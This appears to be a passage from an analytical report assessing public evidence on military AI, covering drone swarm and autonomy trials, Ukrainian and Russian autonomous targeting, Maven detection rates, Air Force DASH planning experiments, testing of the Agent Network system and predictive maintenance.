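Early trials mostly aimed to get more aircraft into the air. Tollast traces them to experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006, which took weeks to plan and relied on a ground computer to feed data to a few drones. By 2015 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station.

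In late 2016, US Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon described the group as leaderless and able to adapt when members joined or left. If that description is right, Perdix met at least some of Bates and Quick's conditions almost nine years before their article. The public announcement included no measurements of how well the drones made decisions or coped with jamming, so outsiders cannot settle the question. OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reached more than 300 air and ground platforms in 2021. Borghoff and colleagues credit it with an open software design and repeated live experiments on how people direct such groups.

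Recent trials have often used fewer vehicles and tried to connect more types. Borghoff and colleagues report that Britain's Software Defined Swarms project compared products from competing companies and left the army with a test bed of eight aircraft. They add that the German-American company Auterion has shown aircraft from different manufacturers working under shared software. In the public descriptions of these systems, they found little evidence of exact rules for coordination or of a separate physical safeguard that could stop a vehicle if an enemy took over its software.

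The Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 extended this effort to three countries. British, American and Australian troops spent two weeks preparing near Copehill Down in southern England and a third taking turns flying missions. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the main achievement was a system that sends information from each nation's drones to that nation's server, then directly to the other two nations' servers. This helps allies share intelligence, but it doesn't show that the drones can coordinate without the servers, which an enemy could jam or attack.

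The teams also pooled training images and agreed on common rules for what the drones may and may not do. The army has not published the number of drones, the error rate for recognising objects or any results under jamming, although it presents AI as a way around jamming. Next year it plans to add virtual drones to real ones to reach the size of swarm that might appear in combat, which suggests that this year's groups were smaller.

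US Africa Command (AFRICOM) has the more specific aim of protecting its troops from several drones attacking at once. In its CURTAIN CALL system, sensors and cameras alert an operator, who can launch a "curtain" of defensive drones. AFRICOM calls these a "synchronized swarm", which could mean either that the drones divide up the attackers themselves or that a ground station directs them. The second test took place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The command's own account, *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (Weiler, 2026), reports that the system tracked a coordinated attack, cued the defenders in near real time and responded faster than in the first test. Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones* (2026) adds that the test included nine interceptors in a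 three-by-three arrangement.

DroneXL (2026) points out that AFRICOM released no count of intercepts and no cost per engagement. Tracking shows that the sensors and links worked, but not that the interceptors could stop anything. A modest success rate might be enough if the interceptors are cheap. DroneXL puts a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $2,000 to $4,000 and a Patriot missile at $4.2 million, so a defender could send several drones at each attacker and still save money. To show how much the extra drones would help, AFRICOM would have to publish results for individual interceptors as well as for the group, because one evasive turn might defeat them all.

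TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish flight in January 2026 that tested the autonomy of a single drone. The ALMA attack drone, made by BAE Systems Bofors with software from Scaleout Systems, flew over a snow-covered range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had drawn the map, set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but did not step in.

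The flight shows that detection, ranking and attack can all run on a small aircraft. It is weak evidence of reliability, because software that chose wrongly one time in three would still have a two-in-three chance of passing a single test. The drone also stayed connected throughout, so the flight did not show how it would behave without a connection. Operating without one is the main military reason for this kind of autonomy. BAE did not mention the strike in its own release about the three-day event.

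Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, selected its own targets before ALMA did. It finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. A working radar can be identified by the signal it emits, whereas camera-based software has to distinguish a military vehicle from other objects that look like one.

### The orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon is also paying for software that links one operator to many vehicles. On 13 January 2026, the Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with up to $100 million in awards. According to the DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the product should turn spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for vehicles of any make. The rounds get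 harder, and companies that fail one drop out.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) describes one of the selected entries. Applied Intuition would supply the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration and Noda AI the software that controls the drones. The entry also includes an open-source OpenAI model, which unnamed sources said would only translate voice commands and would not operate the drones, handle weapons or have authority over targets. A diagram in the entry shows the model between the human operator and the drones.

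Both descriptions can be true, but translation still affects what the drones do. If a commander orders them to search a valley and stay away from the village, and the software omits the second instruction, every drone receives the same incomplete order. A test would therefore need to measure how often the software preserves the full order, including its limits and exceptions, and whether the operator notices when it doesn't. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, said that the human should always understand what the system is doing and why.

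The Los Angeles Times reported in February that the contest would last six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which summarises a department statement of 19 November, reports that the programme has "advanced" and that an official says the work reduces operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and that the department will publish results once the competition ends. Until then, there are no public figures on the reduction in workload, the number of vehicles an operator directed, or how often the software misread an order.

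### Target selection by drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason for giving drones more autonomy, because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, who stays in control because jamming cannot affect the cable.

The most common form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which software completes the attack on a target that the pilot has marked in the video. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that a Ukrainian drone lost its link during an attack in November 2025 and completed the attack on the target its operator had already selected, probably a Russian tank. Russia has fitted a similar function to some of its Geran long-range drones.

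One Ukrainian module guides the drone over the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km/h. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian approaches the target vehicle during that time, or correct the software if it switches to a similar object nearby. However, the pilot still saw the target shortly before the strike and decided to attack it.

Russia's V2U drone probably goes further. McAuliffe writes that Russia reportedly fielded it in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for AI software, and variants from late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment needed for an operator to control them. She concludes that the drone can select and attack targets without human action after launch, which would make it an autonomous weapon system. The wreckage is good evidence that nobody could have approved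 a target in flight, but weaker evidence of how the drone chose its target, because a drone without a radio might also fly to a location its crew had set before launch. The wreckage also does not show how often the software picks the wrong target.

The same uncertainty affects the strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* summarises a New York Times report in which Ukrainian investigators said that the drone, a Russian Molniya, had no radio antenna and chose its own final target. But the TechRadar article also states that the drone locked on only after a human operator had picked the target.

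McAuliffe's account may reconcile the two statements. In her version, operators selected the petrol station as the target area, and the onboard software then picked the exact point to hit, presumably when the drone arrived. Whether that counts as autonomous selection depends on whether the "target" is the station or the object within it. On either reading, the operators could not see who was at the station when the drone arrived. The case is therefore good evidence of a weapon that nobody could stop after launch, although it is poor evidence of one that searches freely for its own targets.

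Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces had attacked targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the attacks and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Fully autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters also reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago. Other reports suggest that those drones had been programmed beforehand, so they may not have selected the targets themselves.

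Predictions about autonomous drones have tended to be premature. Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's drone forces, told *The Economist* in September 2024 that Ukrainian drones would stop needing human pilots within six to eight months. TechRadar notes that this had not happened two years later. McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions in the war, but the available reports suggest that they are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

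### Who measured the hit rates and crew numbers

AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target in the war from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven drones to get one to its target without the software, and between one and two with it.

It is unclear who counted the drones or how. A fair comparison would need similar crews, targets and jamming, with and without the software. If the best units received the new modules first, part of the improvement may be due to their pilots. The figure also measures whether drones reach their targets, not how much damage they do. Steckler adds that strike precision remains low, so a drone can reach its target and still miss the part that matters or do little damage.

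Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting lets his company's drones "capture less than half of the targets", because the targets are camouflaged. If "capture" means finding and locking on to a target, this is a recall of under 50 percent. This is much less favourable than the CSIS figure but doesn't contradict it, because the tasks differ. A drone can be good at reaching an object that a pilot has marked but bad at finding hidden objects by itself.

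Matviyuk has a commercial interest in making his drones look capable, which makes his admission somewhat more credible. It is still one maker's estimate, with no number of attempts, time period or count of false alarms. He thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His company and the other Ukrainian companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

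The hardware on small drones also limits the software they can run. The best object detectors that fit on portable hardware perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, according to Steckler. Both armies exploit the weaknesses of machine vision with inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and covers that hide heat.

Public figures on group size are even weaker evidence of performance. DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian start-up Swarmer has been moving from groups of 25 drones towards groups of 100 or more, but gives no results from combat. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine used 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian strategic bombers. Tollast calls the attack swarm-like because of its machine vision and autopilot software. Both can help a drone flying alone, so they are not evidence that the 117 drones coordinated with each other.

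Swarm software may save fewer staff than expected. Tollast points out that each Ukrainian operator relies on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. If software let one pilot direct five drones instead of one, and one person could supervise all five, the army would save four pilots but still need people to transport, prepare and arm each aircraft. Steckler finds that all uncrewed systems in the war still need at least one human pilot, and often a crew. Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators last year by Tollast's count, so saving pilots would help even if the rest of the crew stayed the same size.

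### Replicator and its successors

The United States has tried to buy drones in large numbers without waiting for true swarming. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service cites a former defence official who said only hundreds were in service by the deadline. The first purchases included attack drones, reconnaissance drones and boats. Seven companies received contracts for software to help the systems work together. The Pentagon released few details about capabilities, and members of Congress complained about difficulty getting information.

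The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the selected drones met the needs of US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war with China. The inspector general completed it in September 2025, but the whole report is classified and there is no redacted version, so the public cannot use it to judge how well the drones work.

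GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a public summary of a classified report from March 2025, examines how the Navy manages its programmes. The classified report found that changing leaders and priorities had slowed investment, and that uncrewed systems had to compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy agreed with all three recommendations and has taken some steps, but GAO still listed them as open in June 2026. These findings help explain delays, but they do not address how reliable the vehicles are, including whether a drone would find the right target or keep working under jamming.

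DAWG has since absorbed Replicator. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before. The almost 240-fold increase exaggerates the growth, because the new request combines uncrewed programmes from across the department, including training and maintenance. The money was not assured. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority.

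The organisation has also changed several times. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered a new office for uncrewed systems that reports directly to the department's leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to bring military drone operations together. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

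Deliveries have since increased. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that in 2026 the new office supplied US Central Command with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. About 95 percent of the items were defensive. The department's own figures cover only deliveries, not how much of the equipment worked in use or how many of the vehicles can coordinate with each other.

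The nearest thing to a public comparison is Drone Dominance, a separate $1 billion purchasing programme that began in December 2025. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and a better score brings a larger order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that after the second round the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that Neros came first in confined spaces, which earned it an order for 14,000 drones, and Perennial Autonomy came first in long-range attacks, which earned it an order for 8,000.

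Tying orders to test results gives makers a reason to build drones that perform well. Buyers can also compare competing products under the same conditions, which is not possible with the Swedish flight or CURTAIN CALL. However, a rank only shows that one drone did better than another. To judge the risk to civilians, a commander would also need to know how often each drone hit something other than its intended target. Neros says its winning model can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which is also how most semi-autonomous attacks in Ukraine work. Such drones, bought by the thousand, are massed drones unless further software makes them work as a swarm.

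## Tests of machine target recognition and machine planning

American forces have tested software and people on the same jobs, both in recognising targets and in drawing up plans. In the published figures, people were better at recognising targets and software was better at planning, but the tests differed too much to show which of the two jobs suits machines better.

### Maven's detection rate

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the February 2024 Bloomberg report that gave these figures. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023. The figures therefore probably describe software from around that year,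 when developers were revising it every 90 days.

If both figures are recall, the software missed or misnamed 40 of every 100 real objects, compared with 16 for the analysts. The summary does not give the number of images, the time the analysts had, or how often the software or the analysts raised false alarms. The result applies only to the recognition models. CSIS distinguishes these from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their detections, so the army could replace a weak model without changing the rest of the platform.

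The comparison measures analysts and software separately, although in practice they work together. Suppose the figures are recall and the analysts' errors are independent of the software's. If the analysts search every image themselves and also check the software's detections, together they could find up to 94 percent of the objects. If they look only at what the software has flagged, and recognise 84 percent of the real objects there, they find 50 percent. The same software could therefore raise or lower the number of targets found, depending on how the unit organises the work.

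But analysts cannot search every image. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Software that finds 60 percent of the vehicles in images nobody would otherwise have opened is a clear gain, provided analysts have time to deal with its false alarms.

Older accounts disagree about Maven's accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. An algorithm that found 80 of 100 real objects but also raised 100 false alarms would have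 80 percent recall, and 56 percent of its detections would be wrong.

Terrain and weather also affect the rate. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere, as one would expect from distribution shift. Soldiers told Probasco that shifting weather had made an algorithm worse, but they were exercising alongside its developers, who could improve it quickly. A unit in combat would have more trouble noticing such a decline, because nobody there knows how many targets the software has missed.

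More recent accounts describe progress without giving a detection rate. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Manson told NPR (Burnett and Kelly, 2026) that she had heard the claim that the military can control the capacity for error rather well, and added that this needs continual testing. The 60 percent figure is too old to describe Maven in late 2026, but general assurances of improvement are no substitute for a newer measured rate.

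### Twenty people and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. These exercises produced the best-known claim about staffing, that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

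An exercise is easier than a war. Its organisers choose how many targets there are and where to put them. Practice targets don't shoot back, and the staff can stop when the exercise ends, whereas a wartime cell has to work around the clock for weeks. The Iraq cell also had to find an enemy who was trying to hide.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. Probasco counts the people in the newer cell but writes that the older one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", which could include people who collected and prepared intelligence for it. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in Scarlet Dragon, and the figure of 20 presumably excludes their engineers.

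Some of the saving probably comes from combining databases. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that were true of all 2,000 people and software took over all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis without AI target recognition. Cukor's percentages are a rough spoken estimate, but they suggest that data integration alone could account for much of the reduction.

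The comparison also measures output, and a cell can match another's output while making more mistakes. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, but Probasco's comparison contains no measure of quality. The organisers knew where the practice targets were, so they could have counted how many the cell missed and how often it chose something that was not a target.

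Higher output may make mistakes harder to catch. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Scarlet Dragon is good evidence that a small staff can handle as many targets as a much larger one once did, but it is unknown whether the smaller staff chooses them equally well.

### The first two DASH experiments

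The Air Force has tested machine planning in a series of short events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each event covers one part of the work of battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Software companies and a team of military programmers write tools for that part, and battle managers try them in a simulated battle at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

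DASH 1, in April 2025, tested tools for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that the crews worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. With the tools, average decision time fell to about a seventh. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions, and their errors were "on par" with human error.

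Because every crew worked without the tools first, practice may explain part of the improvement. The organisers could have checked this by having half the crews start with the tools. The meaning of "on par" is also unclear. If people and software had the same error rate, the software produced more valid solutions but also about three times as many wrong ones as people did.

DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for a target. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), Captain Steven Mohan explains why people are slow at this. A strike may need different weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and the crew has to find an available combination. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that the software made its recommendations in under ten seconds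 and was again about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Within days of that announcement, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters a more cautious account. The software had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed 16 minutes for three, but he said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example that a plan might match a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left the developers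 no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

The general and the official account may not contradict each other, because people's plans contain errors too. Henley gives no error rate for the human crews, so readers cannot tell how high a standard "on par" is. She reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Judging by the phrase "would have", this seems to be an estimate made afterwards, and new problems might have exposed other faults.

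The number of solutions is a doubtful measure of success. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as the human crews took to write three plans of their own. In practice a commander would look only at the top of the list. Collins reports that the tools ranked their solutions, and an airman who took part said the rankings usually came with reasons. The most useful measure would therefore be how often the highest-ranked solution was valid.

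Even the gain in speed depends on how it is calculated. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations came 16 times faster. Claude's figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes give a factor of 120 for a set of plans, and Breaking Defense calculated a factor of 400 per plan. Ohlund's lower figure may include time that people spent working with the software.

### DASH 3 and the 97 percent

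DASH 3 followed in September 2025 and required the tools to generate complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those made by military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The personnel typically took 19 minutes, while the software could produce a plan in under a minute.

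Ohlund gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work with classified networks and real performance data, but in this experiment they used unclassified approximations because approving new software for secret networks can take months.

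These conditions probably lowered the human score. A crew planning an ordinary air mission with its own data might do much better than 48 percent. But the software had not seen the problems before either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of the chances of success for missiles and jammers. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it under time pressure, while the best tools retained everything. That advantage would matter in a real war, when staff also have to absorb unfamiliar information quickly.

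The winning company had prepared its data by putting it all into a common format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. If the Air Force started the clock only when the problem arrived, the figure of under a minute does not include this work. In a war, intelligence reports keep arriving in different formats, so someone would have to repeat at least some of the preparation throughout the operation.

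The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes human performance in general. Choosing the winner after the test tends to exaggerate its quality. If six equally good tools each produced a valid plan 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 97 percent by luck alone. Judges may have scored more plans in the real test, which would reduce this effect, and the effect cannot explain a 49-point gap between software and people. But retesting the winning tool on new problems would give a buyer a better estimate of its future performance. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

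Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither the outlet nor Henley says who the judges were, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Judges who know may score the software's plans too generously because they hope to adopt it, or too harshly because they distrust machines. A blind test would put all the plans into the same format, mix them and have at least two experts score each one independently. How often the experts agreed would show how much a score depends on who gives it.

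A valid plan may still be a poor one if it uses twice as many aircraft as another valid plan or exposes them to greater danger. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point. Her remark covers several tools, so it does not contradict the winner's score, but it suggests that people still had to improve those plans a good deal.

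Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs from the software. This is encouraging, though it depends on what the observers were able to notice. The experiment was also a weak test of the error Claude had described after DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. This tests whether a planner can reroute aircraft, but not whether it will avoid choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

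Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and the experiment measured only one of them, generating courses of action. The results support only the conclusion that, with well-prepared data, at least one tool could produce far more acceptable first drafts than people who faced an unfamiliar problem under stress.

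### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force tried to connect the steps in MASH, a larger version of DASH. One tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third built courses of action. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), different companies built the three tools for each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Getting the tools to work together was a technical achievement, because armed forces often struggle to connect products from competing suppliers.

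Errors can also accumulate when tools are connected, so good scores for the separate tools would not guarantee a good score for the whole chain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still going on but early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no accuracy figure. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six with the tool. He was comparing his team's performance with its own a week earlier, so practice may again explain part of the difference.

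The battle managers at MASH also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers find and fix faults quickly, and the laboratory's leader at the event reported better plans in the second week. It is less suitable for a final test, because the evaluators helped shape the product and the developers have already seen the problems. An independent group with new scenarios would give a more reliable score.

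Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on another round in September. A member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, and software showed the participants during the event how each tool changed the way they worked. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, does not report what share of the plans in this round were valid. Ohlund said that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, since two experts may reasonably prefer different plans. The Air Force would need to record both whether each plan could work and why the judges preferred one plan to another.

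The programme's terms can also be misleading. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after a computer has made, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. Under the more common definition, that person is in the loop. A report that a tool worked well with a "human on the loop" could therefore mean that someone approved every action.

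### Agent Network and the testing of agents

The Pentagon plans to go further with Agent Network, which it launched on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Commanders will get options within seconds, the Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. On its website, it says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", that is, from the design of a whole campaign to a single strike. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from a smaller company, Lumbra.

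The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, but its agents filter what commanders see. If an agent finds 50 possible developments and presents three, the commander chooses among those three and may never learn about the others. A test that covers only the options presented would miss an important omission, so testers also need to know what the agents left out.

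In an August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues examine how testers could support the department's promise of rigorous testing. They identify eight assumptions of established test methods that hold less well for agents. For example, testers normally assume that they can define the range of situations a system will face and that the system will stay the same after the test. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools, and one that keeps a memory may behave differently a week later even if nobody has updated it.

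Agents can also fail as a group even when each does its own job properly. One agent might assign a tanker aircraft to a strike while another assigns the same tanker to a rescue. Each plan is valid on its own, but the crew can carry out only one. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict, and after a failure it may be hard to determine which agent caused it.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the available evidence cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They think testers could still support narrower claims if the methods for measuring them mature. Four of these are:

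- The system works within a defined mission. Testers would specify the tasks and conditions for which their results hold, and the military would need new tests before using the system outside them.
- The system reaches its answer in an acceptable way. An agent might recommend the right bridge on the basis of an old photograph and score full marks. It would fail once the photograph no longer matched the bridge, so testers have to examine the sources and steps as well as the answer.
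- Software enforces the limits while the agent is running. For example, a separate program could block an agent from a forbidden database, which is safer than an instruction that the agent might misread.
- Testers know how much the results vary between runs. They would give the system the same problem many times and record how often its recommendation changes.

A system that completes 100 independent runs without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the system remembers earlier runs, the runs are not independent and the uncertainty is larger. Testers would have to reset its memory before each run, then test separately how its behaviour changes as the memory fills.

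Some evidence can come only from using an agent, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field it as one that officials must keep reviewing. They recommend introducing the system in stages, monitoring its behaviour and setting conditions under which old test results expire. A change of language model would be an obvious condition. If the Pentagon replaced Claude in a targeting tool with another company's model, the earlier results would be for a different system. Someone would also need to be responsible for the risks that testers could not measure.

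Richard and colleagues also interviewed experts, but they did not test Agent Network or any other command system. Their paper is therefore evidence about how much confidence the existing tests can justify, but it cannot show how often agents make mistakes or whether a commander can supervise them effectively. Studying supervision would require experiments with people. Those experiments depend on the measurements described above, because operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if someone has established how well it performs.

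## Prediction and uncrewed vehicles in military supply and maintenance

Maintenance predictions should be among the easiest military predictions to check. When software warns that a gearbox is about to fail, a mechanic can remove it and look for cracks, whereas a strike often destroys the evidence needed to check the prediction behind it. The Pentagon has had a policy on predictive maintenance since 2002, but most of the US armed services still cannot show how much it helps.

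### From sensor readings to an early replacement

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit report to Congress, explains predictive maintenance with the example of a tyre. A unit can wait until the tyre bursts, which may damage the suspension and injure people. It can also replace the tyre after 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. With predictive maintenance, mechanics use sensor readings and past records to estimate when that particular tyre will wear out, and replace it shortly before.

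Sensors on a helicopter gearbox might measure vibration and temperature. A model compares the readings with those that preceded past failures of the same type of gearbox and estimates the chance that this one will fail within a set period, such as the next month. If the chance is above a threshold, mechanics replace the gearbox early. They then record the condition of the old one so that analysts can check and improve the model.

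The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In an invented example, replacing a gearbox that would have lasted the month wastes $10,000 in parts and labour. A gearbox that fails without warning grounds the aircraft and costs $90,000 more than a planned replacement. If p is the chance of failure, replacing the gearbox wastes (1 − p) × $10,000 on average, and leaving it in loses p × $90,000 on average. The two are equal when

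p = cost of a needless replacement ÷ (cost of a needless replacement + cost of a missed failure)

Here that is 10,000 ÷ 100,000, so the unit should replace any gearbox with more than a 10 percent chance of failing.

Suppose the unit has 100 such helicopters. The model gives ten gearboxes a 40 percent chance of failing, 20 a 15 percent chance and 70 a 2 percent chance. If these estimates are right, the average results for a month are as follows:

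| Gearboxes replaced | Needless replacements | Missed failures | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.4 | $756,000 |
| The 10 at 40% | 6 | 4.4 | $456,000 |
| The 30 at 15% or more | 23 | 1.4 | $356,000 |
| All 100 | 91.6 | 0 | $916,000 |

Under the cheapest policy, 23 of the 30 replaced gearboxes would have lasted the month. Mechanics might well stop trusting the warnings, even though the threshold is right for these costs. GAO cites an airline's claim that more than 95 percent of its warnings are valid. The airline may have excellent sensors, or it may have set its threshold so high that it misses failures it could have prevented cheaply.

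The threshold changes with the costs. If a failure would probably kill the crew and the unit puts the cost of a failure at $990,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent and the unit should replace all 100 gearboxes. If instead spares are so scarce that each needless replacement grounds another helicopter, at a cost of $90,000, the threshold rises from its original level to 50 percent and the unit should replace none. War can make failures more dangerous and spares scarcer at the same time, so a threshold chosen in peacetime needs review even if the model is still accurate.

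### Audits and claimed savings

In January 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing whether the department tracked the effects of predictive maintenance and had met its initial goals. According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*, the auditors had to change their objective during planning because they found that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance. The resulting report, *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance* (2022), warns that the department could miss chances to cut costs and keep more equipment available.

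GAO similarly found in December 2022 that the services were running trials on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

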